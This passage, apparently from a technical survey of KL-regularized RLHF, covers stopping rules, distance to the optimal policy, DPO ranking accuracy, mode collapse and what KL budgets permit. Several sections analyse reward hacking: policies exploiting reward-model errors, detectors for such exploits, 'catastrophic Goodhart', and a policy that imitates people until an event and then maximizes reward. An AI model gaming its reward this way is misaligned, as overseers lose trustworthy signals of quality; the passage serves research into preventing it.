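Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, the √(log M) curve had a clearer advantage.

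The experiments tested how high the peak was, not the divergence at which it occurred, so they support the recommended KL budget only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy. They used best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses and reweighted the same samples to approximate the tilted distribution. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a budget in nats that suits best-of-n could stop a PPO run much too early.

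Both analyses assume that the comparisons are fixed before optimization begins. Developers can instead collect new comparisons partway through and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run of length d into k such rounds would add β_RL · d · log k to the gold score. With the made-up coefficients above, two rounds would add 1.24 to the gain of 1.79. Gao and colleagues assume that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together, and they expect the calculation to fail when the rounds become very short.

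### Choosing a stopping rule

A stopping rule has to detect or predict the peak in true reward without direct access to it. The main options need different kinds of information:

| Stop when | What developers need | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| KL reaches a threshold | The divergence at the peak in a comparable run | The peak moves with the reward model, the data or the training method |
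| A fixed number of steps or epochs ends | The time of the peak in a comparable run | A run that learns faster passes the peak before the deadline |
| Held-out judgments get worse | Repeated evaluations by people or by another model | Noise hides the decline, or the judge has the same biases as the reward model |
| Proxy reward rises too slowly for the amount of change | A bound on the error in the proxy | A bound that is too low removes the guarantee, and a high one sacrifices reward |
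| A detector flags too many unusual responses | A specially trained reward model and samples from the starting model | The detector misses exploits that look ordinary and flags good answers that look unusual |

A KL threshold is easy to apply because most training code already estimates the divergence. The multi-style project used one when it discarded runs above 20 nats. But policies with the same divergence can have changed in very different ways. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift in ways that affect neither proxy nor gold reward, and that a well-aimed change could alter its behavior substantially with little divergence.

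A fixed number of epochs is even simpler, but the DPO runs that peaked after a quarter of an epoch show the danger. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, compared this kind of rule with two others for platforms that train models for many customers at once. They simulated RLHF runs in which 60% peaked and then declined, and 40% kept improving:

| Rule | Declining runs that it stopped | Healthy runs that it stopped |
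|---|---|---|
| Stop at 50% or 65% of the planned run | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop after two consecutive falls in a held-out score | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The rule based on held-out scores also keeps the best checkpoint, so stopping late wastes computing time but doesn't worsen the final model. The rule needs frequent evaluation to save much computation. Testing every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, while testing every 30% saved less than 1%.

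The simulated curves may be smoother and simpler than real ones, and those that declined always had a single peak. If a real score is flat apart from noise, six evaluations have a 52% chance of including two consecutive falls. A false alarm does little harm on a flat curve, but during a temporary dip it could end a run that would have improved much more.

Human judges would be the most direct source of held-out scores, but they are expensive. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from a 53% one by two standard errors takes about 5,000 comparisons per checkpoint. Judges can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If people make the same mistakes when labeling data for the reward model and when evaluating checkpoints, the held-out score will keep rising while the policy gets worse.

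A model can judge far more responses for the same money, but it has its own biases, such as the possible preference for long answers that Singhal and colleagues warned about. However, choosing among ten checkpoints puts much less optimization pressure on a judge than training against it for thousands of steps.

### A rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that one stopping rule prevents any fall in true reward if developers know how wrong the proxy could be. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the entries, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which a policy could move. They measure the proxy's error as the angle θ between its direction and that of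 the true reward, counting only directions in which policies can move.

Suppose that training is moving the policy at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true reward lies a further θ away, at an angle of φ + θ. Moving can lower the true reward only if this total exceeds 90 degrees. Training is therefore safe as long as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) ≥ sin θ · (length of the proxy's reward vector)

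and the rule is to stop as soon as this fails. (The loop condition in the paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed.) At first training can head straight toward higher proxy reward, so φ is zero. The angle grows when the policy reaches a limit, such as an action whose probability has fallen to zero, and has to turn.

For a single response, the occupancy measure is the list of response probabilities. In the four-response example, moving straight toward higher proxy reward brings A's probability to zero and D's to 78% before the policy has to turn by 43 degrees. A developer who is sure that θ is at most 45 degrees can continue past that point, while one who allows for 50 degrees has to stop there. If D's true reward is 0 instead of 4, θ is actually 93 degrees, and even the first step toward higher proxy reward lowers the true reward.

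The angle θ weights every response equally, however rarely the reference model would produce it. Most possible strings are nonsense that a reward model never saw in training, so its accuracy on ordinary text is weak evidence about θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments or from the amount of training data, but for a language model, any bound on θ that covers all possible strings may be too large to allow much training.

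In tests in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks with up to 512 states, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this reward because it guards against a fall in any true reward within the angle θ, even though most of them would have kept rising.

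The guarantee still holds under some violations of its assumptions. If θ is an overestimate, or the gains from training don't shrink steadily, the rule may stop training at a poor point but still prevents a fall. If θ is an underestimate, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule at all. The rule also needs the occupancy measure, which Karwowski and colleagues say is resource-intensive and noisy to estimate by sampling.

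### Stopping when a detector objects

Developers can look for signs that the policy has started to exploit the reward model, instead of bounding the reward model's error in advance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers and is penalized for keeping information that doesn't help predict preferences. Responses from the starting model form a cluster in this compressed space. In tests on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most responses that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking fell far outside the cluster.

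Their detector measures how far each new response is from the center of the cloud, allowing for the cloud's shape. If the cloud is roughly normally distributed, a chi-squared test gives the probability that the starting model would produce a response at least that far out. The detector flags a response when this probability is below 1%, so it should flag about 1% of the starting model's responses. When Miao and colleagues trained policies against an ordinary reward model, the flagged share stayed low at first and rose sharply later. They propose using this rise as a signal to stop training.

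Developers can apply the detector to a policy trained with any reward model, but they must also train InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation didn't reliably correspond to reward hacking. GPT-4's labels covered only familiar problems (excessive caution, irrelevant answers, and wordy or repetitive text), so the tests don't show whether the detector would catch a new kind of exploit, especially one whose responses resemble the starting model's.

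Miao and colleagues also use the distance from the cloud as a training penalty in place of the KL penalty, and judges preferred the resulting policies in most comparisons. But this penalty pushes the policy to keep its responses inside the cloud, whether or not they are good. A low share of flagged responses is then weaker evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the reward model, so developers would need a separate signal to decide when to stop.

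## Checking whether a finished run reached its target

Developers can watch reward and KL divergence throughout a run, but neither number reveals how far the policy is from π*. The identity behind the tilted distribution does:

KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z(x) − J(π)/β

J is the policy's score on the penalized objective, which developers can estimate by sampling responses from the policy. In the four-response example at β = 1, log Z is 0.97, and the distances are:

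| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | J | KL to π*, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| π* with D removed | 1.03 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Unpenalized gradient run, stopped at the reward of π* | 1.65 | 1.17 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Optimum with k3 in the loss | 3.01 | 2.66 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Always D | 4 | 4.61 | −0.61 | 1.57 |
| π* | 1.65 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0 |

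The gradient run reaches exactly the same reward as π*, but it is slightly further from π* than the untrained model is. The policy trained with k3 in the loss reaches nearly twice that reward and is even further from π*.

J is enough to rank runs that share a reward, a reference model and a β, because log Z is the same for all of them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses it as an evaluation metric for this reason. If one run's J is 0.2 higher than another's at β = 0.1, it is 2 nats closer to π*. But the better run could still be 0.1 nats from π* or 10, and we need log Z to calculate that distance.

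### Why log Z is hard to estimate

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. We can estimate it by averaging over samples from that model, but the samples may miss a few very rare responses that can dominate Z.

For example, the three-response run that stopped at a plateau has a log Z of 1.51 and a J/β of 1.07, so it is 0.44 nats from π*. If its developers estimate log Z from 10,000 responses drawn from the reference model, they, like PPO, will probably never see the odd string. Without it, they will estimate log Z at 1.07 and conclude that the run reached its target exactly. If the string appears once, they will estimate log Z at 2.95 and the distance at 1.88 nats.

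Long responses make this worse. As a rule of thumb, the method needs about exp(KL(π* ‖ π₀)) samples per prompt, because a typical response from π* is about that many times as probable under π* as under the reference model. That is about 22,000 samples for a target 10 nats from the reference and about 10 trillion for one 30 nats away. With too few samples, the estimate of log Z is too low on average, which makes the run look closer to π* than it is.

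Developers can also sample responses from the trained policy and compute r/β − log(π/π₀) for each. At π* this quantity equals log Z for every response, so if it varies, the policy differs from π*. Equal values don't prove that the policy has reached π*, however. For the policy that never answers D, the quantity is 0.73 for A, B and C, but the policy is still 0.23 nats from π*.

The check is easier when rewards are 0 or 1. If the reference model passes a test 20% of the time and β = 0.5, then Z = 0.8 + 0.2 · exp(2) = 2.28, and the target π* passes 65% of the time. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) shows that, for a policy on the path of tilted distributions, the KL divergence to the target equals the divergence between two coin flips, one with the policy's pass rate and one with the target's. A policy on that path that passes half the time is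 therefore about 0.05 nats from the target. For any other policy, the same calculation gives only a lower bound on the divergence, because a policy can match the target's pass rate and still write every correct answer in the same way.

### Bounding log Z from both sides

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more efficient estimator that works much like Agentic Monte Carlo, but token by token. A learned "twist function" predicts how much weight the possible completions of each unfinished response will carry in the target, and the method drops or copies responses accordingly. The product of the average weights from each step is an estimate of Z that is correct on average, whatever the quality of the twist function. The logarithm of this estimate is, on average, a lower bound on log Z.

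For an upper bound, the researchers need one exact sample from π*. They plant it among the others and keep it through every round of dropping and copying. The estimate is then too high on average, because the planted response tends to contribute a lot to it. In the three-response example, repeating the check many times with plain sampling and 10,000 responses would give averages of 1.25 without a planted sample and 1.88 with one. The true value, 1.51, lies between these bounds, which place the run's distance from π* between 0.18 and 0.81 nats. More samples or better twist functions bring the bounds closer together.

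The main difficulty is getting exact samples. The acceptance test described earlier produces them, but in one task it could need hundreds of thousands of draws. When Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues raised a classifier's probability to the tenth power, which corresponds to β = 0.1, they had no exact samples. Developers often use a β this small, so for many real runs only the lower bound is available.

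The researchers used these bounds to measure policies trained with PPO and with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(π* ‖ π). A 33-million-parameter model wrote toxic stories, GPT-2 Medium wrote one-star reviews, and a third task was to fill in 15 tokens before a given 10-token ending:

| Task | PPO: KL(π ‖ π*) | PPO: KL(π* ‖ π) | DPG: KL(π ‖ π*) | DPG: KL(π* ‖ π) |
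|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Filling in text | 19.37 | 14.07 | 13.27 | 4.90 |

A distance of 0.98 nats is substantial. A policy that omitted 62% of the target's probability, but kept the rest in the right proportions, would be equally far away. In the third task, PPO ended about 1.3 nats per token from the target. One network had to handle thousands of different endings in that task, so limited capacity may explain part of the gap.

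These models were small and wrote short texts at the equivalent of β = 1. There don't seem to be comparable measurements for models of current size, perhaps because of the sampling problem.

### Ranking accuracy as a cheaper test

The ratio of two responses' probabilities under π* doesn't depend on Z. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, built a test on this fact. They counted how often a model gives the preferred response in a comparison at least as much probability as the rejected one, and called the share its ranking accuracy. If a fraction α of raters prefer y_w to y_l and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, then

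π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = [π₀(y_w|x) / π₀(y_l|x)] · [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

The ideal ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons for which this ratio exceeds 1, and it can be below 100%. Suppose the reference model favors the rejected response by 20 nats and β = 0.1. An 80% preference for the chosen response moves the log-ratio by 13.9 nats, so the ranking is still wrong at the optimum. A 90% preference moves it by 22 nats, which corrects the ranking.

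Chen and colleagues compared actual and ideal accuracy for four models with 7 billion parameters, using comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference learning. They didn't have the exact β for every model, so they tried a range, and the table gives the median ideal value:

| Model | Whole response: actual | Whole response: ideal | Adjusted for length: actual | Adjusted for length: ideal |
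|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The shortfalls range from 19 to 59 percentage points. Accuracy for whole responses is below 50% partly because people tend to prefer longer responses, which are less probable.

The shortfall only partly measures failed optimization. The ideal value assumes training on the true proportions of raters who prefer each response, but most datasets record only one judgment per comparison. The models also may not have trained on the comparisons used to test them, so poor generalization could lower their actual accuracy.

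A controlled experiment avoids the second problem. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a dataset of conversations and checked the rankings of the training examples themselves. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss was lowest.

If the reference model favors the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.693. With β = 0.1, it has to fall to 0.598 to reverse a lead of 2 nats, 0.313 for 10 nats and 0.007 for 50 nats. The weight on the update shrinks along with the loss, to 0.007 at the point where a 50-nat lead reverses. DPO can therefore reduce its loss a great deal by widening the margins on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. Training logs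 often report reward accuracy, which counts a pair as correct if the chosen response gained more log-probability than the rejected one, so it can reach 100% without any change in ranking.

Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO training in practice ends far from its theoretical optimum. However, they used validation loss to decide when to stop, and training longer would not necessarily have produced a better model. In another Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate (as judged by GPT-4) rose together at first, but later win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

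These models are now several generations old. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) still lists difficulty correcting wrong rankings as a known limitation of DPO, and *AMaPO* (2025) uses ranking accuracy as its main tool for analyzing training. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports that every ranking-based method it tested ordered responses better than the corresponding unaligned model. That result shows improvement over the starting point but doesn't show how far the trained models remain from the optimum. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the ideal value on models from 2025 or 2026, so the current size of the shortfall is unknown.

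### Where a gap comes from

Every departure from π* lowers J, because no policy can score higher. But the causes push reward and divergence in different directions, which helps to tell them apart:

| Cause | Reward compared with π* | KL from reference compared with π* | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | Usually lower | Usually lower | More training |
| Poor exploration | Lower | Usually lower | Samples of the missing responses |
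| Limited model class | Either | Either | A more flexible policy |
| Gradient noise | Either | Either | Smaller steps or larger batches |
| Code that optimizes a different objective | Either (higher with k3 in the loss) | Either (higher with k3 in the loss) | Correcting the code |

Much longer training largely closed the gap in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment with a known reward, so the shortfall came mostly from too few steps. Poor exploration leaves a gap that ordinary training may never close. If the policy never samples responses that hold a fraction m of the target's probability, it stays at least −log(1 − m) nats from the target. In the three-response run, m was 36% and this minimum was 0.44 nats.

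A limited model class can also keep a run from reaching π*, and the size of the remaining gap depends on the training method. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyze the case where no setting of the policy's parameters can produce π*. If the reward model is accurate and the optimization exact, RLHF still finds the policy in the class with the highest J, which is also the one closest to π*. DPO can end up with a worse policy, even with unlimited data. If the reward model is too limited instead, DPO can do better because it doesn't need one.

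Gradient noise keeps the policy fluctuating around the optimum. For small random errors in the log-probabilities of responses, the gap is about half their variance. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 per token add up to a gap of about 0.6 nats over 500 tokens. Noise can raise or lower the reward, but it always lowers J on average.

### When the target itself is narrow

Fine-tuned models often give nearly the same answer every time, and this can happen even when training succeeds. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that under common settings, the optimum of the penalized objective, π*, puts most of its probability on one kind of response, so a perfectly trained policy would too.

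One reason is a small β. At β = 0.001, a reward 0.01 higher than another response's multiplies a response's probability relative to the other by exp(10), or about 22,000. The other reason is that responses with equal rewards, such as correct answers under an automatic test, keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, so lowering β doesn't make the rarer ones more likely relative to the more common ones.

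*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that the penalized optimum gives every response some probability if the reference model does, and infers that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it guarantees very little diversity. For example, at β = 0.25, π* satisfies the theorem while giving D 99.7% of the probability and A 0.0007%.

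The direction of the KL divergence affects which responses a policy loses when it falls short of its target π*, but it doesn't explain why a target is narrow. KL(π ‖ π*) and KL(π* ‖ π) are both zero only at π*, so a policy that reaches the target is the same whichever one is minimized. This is an objection to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which attributes the narrowness to minimizing KL(π ‖ π*) because it lets the policy omit responses, and argues that KL(π* ‖ π) would force the policy to cover the whole target.

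If the target is the problem, the fix is to change the reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes raising the rewards of good responses that are rare under the reference model until they are as likely under the target as a common good response. B starts out 30 times as likely as D. To make them equally likely when both are correct, the method would add β · log 30 to D's reward, which is 3.4 points at β = 1 and 0.34 at β = 0.1. In experiments on language models and a model that generates molecules, this increased diversity without lowering quality. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure toward collapse comes from the average reward in the objective and that the KL term only opposes it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability.

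Developers can tell which explanation fits a run by checking whether the log-ratios between pairs of responses match the target's. For C and B at β = 1, the target's log-ratio is log(0.09/0.30) + 1 = −0.20, so π* slightly favors B. The unpenalized gradient run in the opening table has a log-ratio of 1.10 in favor of C, so it does not match the target. If a narrow policy matches the predicted ratios, more training would not make it more diverse. The comparison has to include rare responses, which developers may need to write themselves or obtain from another model.

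### How fast learning should be

There is some theoretical reason to expect the penalized optimum to be easier to reach than the reward maximum. In earlier analyses, the number of ratings or comparisons a learner needs to get within ε of the best possible J was proportional to 1/ε², the same as without a penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that the number is proportional to 1/(βε) when ε is small enough, and that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. For such ε, reducing the shortfall tenfold takes ten times as much data, instead of a hundred times.

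The improvement comes from the tilted distribution changing smoothly with the reward. If the reward model overrates D by 0.1 at β = 1, the resulting policy is about 0.0009 nats from the right one. Doubling the error to 0.2 quadruples the distance to 0.0036 nats. The loss is proportional to the squared error in the reward, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data. Without a penalty, a small error can switch the policy entirely from one response to another.

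Their algorithm collects ratings of the reference model's responses, fits a reward, moves to the tilted distribution for that reward, and collects ratings there before fitting the reward again. Large language models break several of the assumptions:

- **Exact optimization.** The proof gives the learner an oracle that returns the tilted distribution for any reward. The theorem therefore covers errors in the reward and leaves out the gap that this section has been measuring.
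- **A reward model that can be exactly right.** The true reward has to be bounded and belong to the class of functions that the learner can fit. Human preferences offer no such guarantee.
- **Coverage.** Errors on the reference model's typical responses have to limit errors on all the others. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary text but overrates a rare string badly violates this.
- **A small range of rewards.** With comparisons instead of ratings, the required amount of data contains a factor of exp(B), where B is the largest possible reward. For B = 10 that factor is about 22,000.

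The faster rate also helps only once the policy is within about 1 nat of its target. Ignoring constants, 1/(βε) is smaller than 1/ε² only when ε is below β, and a shortfall of β in J corresponds to a KL divergence of exactly 1 nat from π*. PPO was roughly that close on two of the three small tasks above, and 19 nats away on the third.

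## Working out what a KL budget permits

A run's KL divergence from the reference model is easy to estimate, while its distance from π* is often impractical to measure. The KL divergence limits how often the policy can do things the reference model rarely does, whether or not training converged. With an assumption about the reward, it also limits how much reward the policy can gain.

### How common a rare behavior can become

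Sort all possible responses into those that show some behavior, such as giving out a password, and those that don't. Suppose the reference model shows the behavior with probability q and the policy with probability p. The divergence then splits exactly into four terms:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] + p · KL_with + (1 − p) · KL_without

KL_with compares how the two models divide probability among the responses that show the behavior, and KL_without does the same for the rest. Neither can be negative, so any policy within a budget of K nats satisfies

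**p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ K**

This is a case of the data processing inequality, which says that replacing each response with a coarser summary can't increase the divergence. For a one-in-a-million behavior and p = 9.5%, the left-hand side is 0.095 · log 95,000 + 0.905 · log 0.905 = 1.09 − 0.09 = 1.00, so a budget of 1 nat allows the behavior in up to 9.5% of responses. The table gives the highest p for other cases:

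| Probability under the reference model | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats | 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% | 76% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 27% | 52% | 97% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 20% | 39% | 74% |

The limit on how often the policy can show a behavior falls slowly as the behavior becomes rarer in the reference model, because it depends on the logarithm of q, the reference model's probability of showing it. To guarantee that a policy within 10 nats of the reference model shows a behavior less than 1% of the time, the reference model would have to show it less than once in 10⁴³⁷ responses. If the reference model shows the behavior once in a million responses, the same guarantee requires a KL budget of about 0.08 nats.

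This is the tightest limit that follows from K and q alone. If the reward is 1 for responses that show the behavior and 0 for all others, the tilted distribution keeps the relative probabilities of responses within each group the same, so KL_with and KL_without are zero and all of the divergence comes from the behavior becoming more common.

Most policies make a given behavior less likely than their divergence permits. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 has a divergence of 5.9 nats, which would permit a one-in-a-million behavior up to 48% of the time. But the behavior can appear in the chosen response only if it appears in one of the 1,000 samples, so its probability is at most 0.1%.

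The budget is usually an average over prompts, in which case p and q are averages over the same prompts. If 1% of prompts are about chemistry, a policy with an average divergence of 1 nat could diverge by 100 nats on those prompts and not at all on the others. To use the limit, developers also need to know q. To be 95% confident that q is below one in a million, they need about 3 million samples from the reference model with no occurrences.

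### A stronger limit at the optimum

The tilted distribution obeys a limit on every single response. Its formula gives π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). The numerator is at most exp(r_max/β), and Z, as an average of such terms, is at least exp(r_min/β). Therefore

**π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ≤ exp[(r_max − r_min)/β]**

The same factor limits any group of responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no behavior can become more than exp(10), or about 22,000, times as common, so a behavior found in one in a million responses can rise to at most 2.2%. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 485 million, and the limit no longer constrains a behavior that rare. The limit holds only if the reward is bounded, and most reward models produce unbounded rewards.

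Since Z is also at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the reference model's average reward, a response's probability grows by a factor of at most exp[(r(x, y) − r̄)/β]. For response D in the four-response example at β = 1, this limit is 32.5, compared with the general limit of 54.6 and the true factor of 20.8.

A policy that hasn't reached π* can break these limits. The policy that always answers D makes D 100 times as likely as the reference model does. Even a policy close to π* can show a behavior much more often than π* does, because the two-outcome inequality applies again with π* in place of the reference model. If π* shows a behavior 2.2% of the time and a run ends 1 nat from π*, about where PPO ended on two of the small tasks described earlier, the policy could show the behavior 44% of the time.

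### How much reward a budget can buy

No policy can score more than β log Z on the penalized objective, for any positive β, and this limits the gain in reward. Subtract the reference model's average reward from all rewards, and let G be the policy's gain in average reward and K its divergence from the reference model. Then

G − βK ≤ β log{average over π₀ of exp[(r − r̄)/β]}

The right-hand side depends on how often the reference model produces responses with extreme rewards. Suppose these tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, the reward is sub-Gaussian, which means that the logarithm on the right is at most σ²/(2β²) for every β. Then

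G ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This is the expression that Aouad and colleagues minimized for normally distributed rewards, with 1/β in place of t, and it gives the same result:

**G ≤ σ √(2K)**

A policy can therefore gain at most 2σ with a budget of 2 nats and 4σ with 8 nats. When rewards are exactly normal, the tilted distribution reaches these limits.

Mroueh (2024) proves this bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* and concludes that a better training algorithm can't improve on it, because the bound depends only on the reward's tails under the reference model. The proof would be simpler if rewards were bounded, but Mroueh points out that most reward models have no built-in limit on their scores.

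The argument works for any quantity with light tails, including the true reward, and for its negative. So a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference model can raise or lower the average true reward by at most 0.2σ.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

The square-root bound fails when extreme rewards are too common. A distribution has a heavy right tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward has such a tail, then for any KL budget, however small, and any target, some policy within the budget has an average reward above the target.

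The construction takes the responses with rewards above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/tail probability), and if the reward is heavy-tailed, it approaches zero as t grows.

For example, suppose that a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and that c = 10. Rewards above the threshold average 1.5t, so the gain is about 15 at every threshold:

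| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it, reference model | Probability of exceeding it, policy | Gain in average reward | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

If the probability were exp(−t) instead, the same construction would gain 10 points and cost about 10 nats at every threshold.

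Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail and the true reward doesn't, some policies within the KL budget have an enormous proxy reward but about the same true reward as the reference model. Such a policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time and very occasionally produces a response that the reward model scores far too highly. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the true reward fails to improve rather than falling sharply.

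With a heavy tail, training also has no tilted distribution to converge to, because Z, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite at every β. Strictly, a model that writes texts of limited length has a finite number of possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be truly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

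The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, possibly along with the true reward. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. They argue informally that once the proxy reward is very high, improving ordinary responses uses more of the budget for the same gain in proxy reward than making the rare exploits more extreme and letting ordinary responses get worse.

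### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. As β approaches zero, the average true reward under the tilted distribution grows without limit if

- the true reward and the error both have light tails,
- they are independent under the reference model,
- the true reward has no upper bound, and
- the proxy reward has a continuous distribution.

Because the true reward and the error are independent, exp[(true reward + error)/β] is a product of two independent factors, so the penalized optimum favors responses with high true reward exactly as it would if there were no error. This result concerns the exact optimum, which may not exist when the tails are only slightly lighter than heavy tails. For example, if the probability of exceeding t is exp(−t), the optimum exists only for β above 1.

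Independence is hard to weaken. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the mean have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The most extreme proxy scores then come from mediocre responses with lucky errors. Selecting for ever higher scores pushes the average true reward toward 1 and no further, although the true reward itself has no maximum. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but within the mediocre range high scores still favor the better responses.)

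To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The small model's scores for random strings looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous.

Random samples give little information about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored too highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model and would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, which is very little for that much divergence. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so a much better exploit may exist.

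The scores suggest that errors are light-tailed, although tests of the proxy reward alone can't prove this. Gao and colleagues still saw true reward fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on true reward, because responses with large errors tend to have features people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone doesn't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

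A bounded reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can distort the goal when the true reward has heavy tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading agent with a clipped reward would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

### Closeness to an imitator

These limits all bound how far the policy is from the reference model, but developers often care more about how far it is from the people whose behavior the reference model learned to predict. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close in KL divergence to an imitator that is close to people, and still be infinitely far from them.

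Suppose the people never take some action and the imitator takes it one time in a million. KL(people ‖ imitator) is then about a millionth of a nat, so the imitation is almost perfect by the measure used in training. A policy can take the action 9.5% of the time and still be within 1 nat of the imitator, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite because the people never take that action. Training reduces the imitator's average error on what the people actually did, so it does little to correct the small probabilities the imitator gives to everything else.

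Their main theorem explains why an ideal imitator would still leave such openings. The theorem concerns a predictor that uses Bayes' rule over all computable explanations of the data and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability (Solomonoff induction). One program imitates the people in the data, while another imitates them until a certain event happens and then maximizes reward. If the event has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions, so past data cannot distinguish them. The second program has a lower prior probability only because it is longer.

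If describing the event and the reward-maximizing behavior takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives the second program at least about a millionth of the probability it gives the first. After the event, a policy can follow the second program while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator to at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, over its whole lifetime. The theorem therefore implies that in an unprecedented situation, some nearly reward-maximizing policy is close to the imitator, even if the people being imitated would never behave that way. The policy can be closer when the event is simpler to describe.

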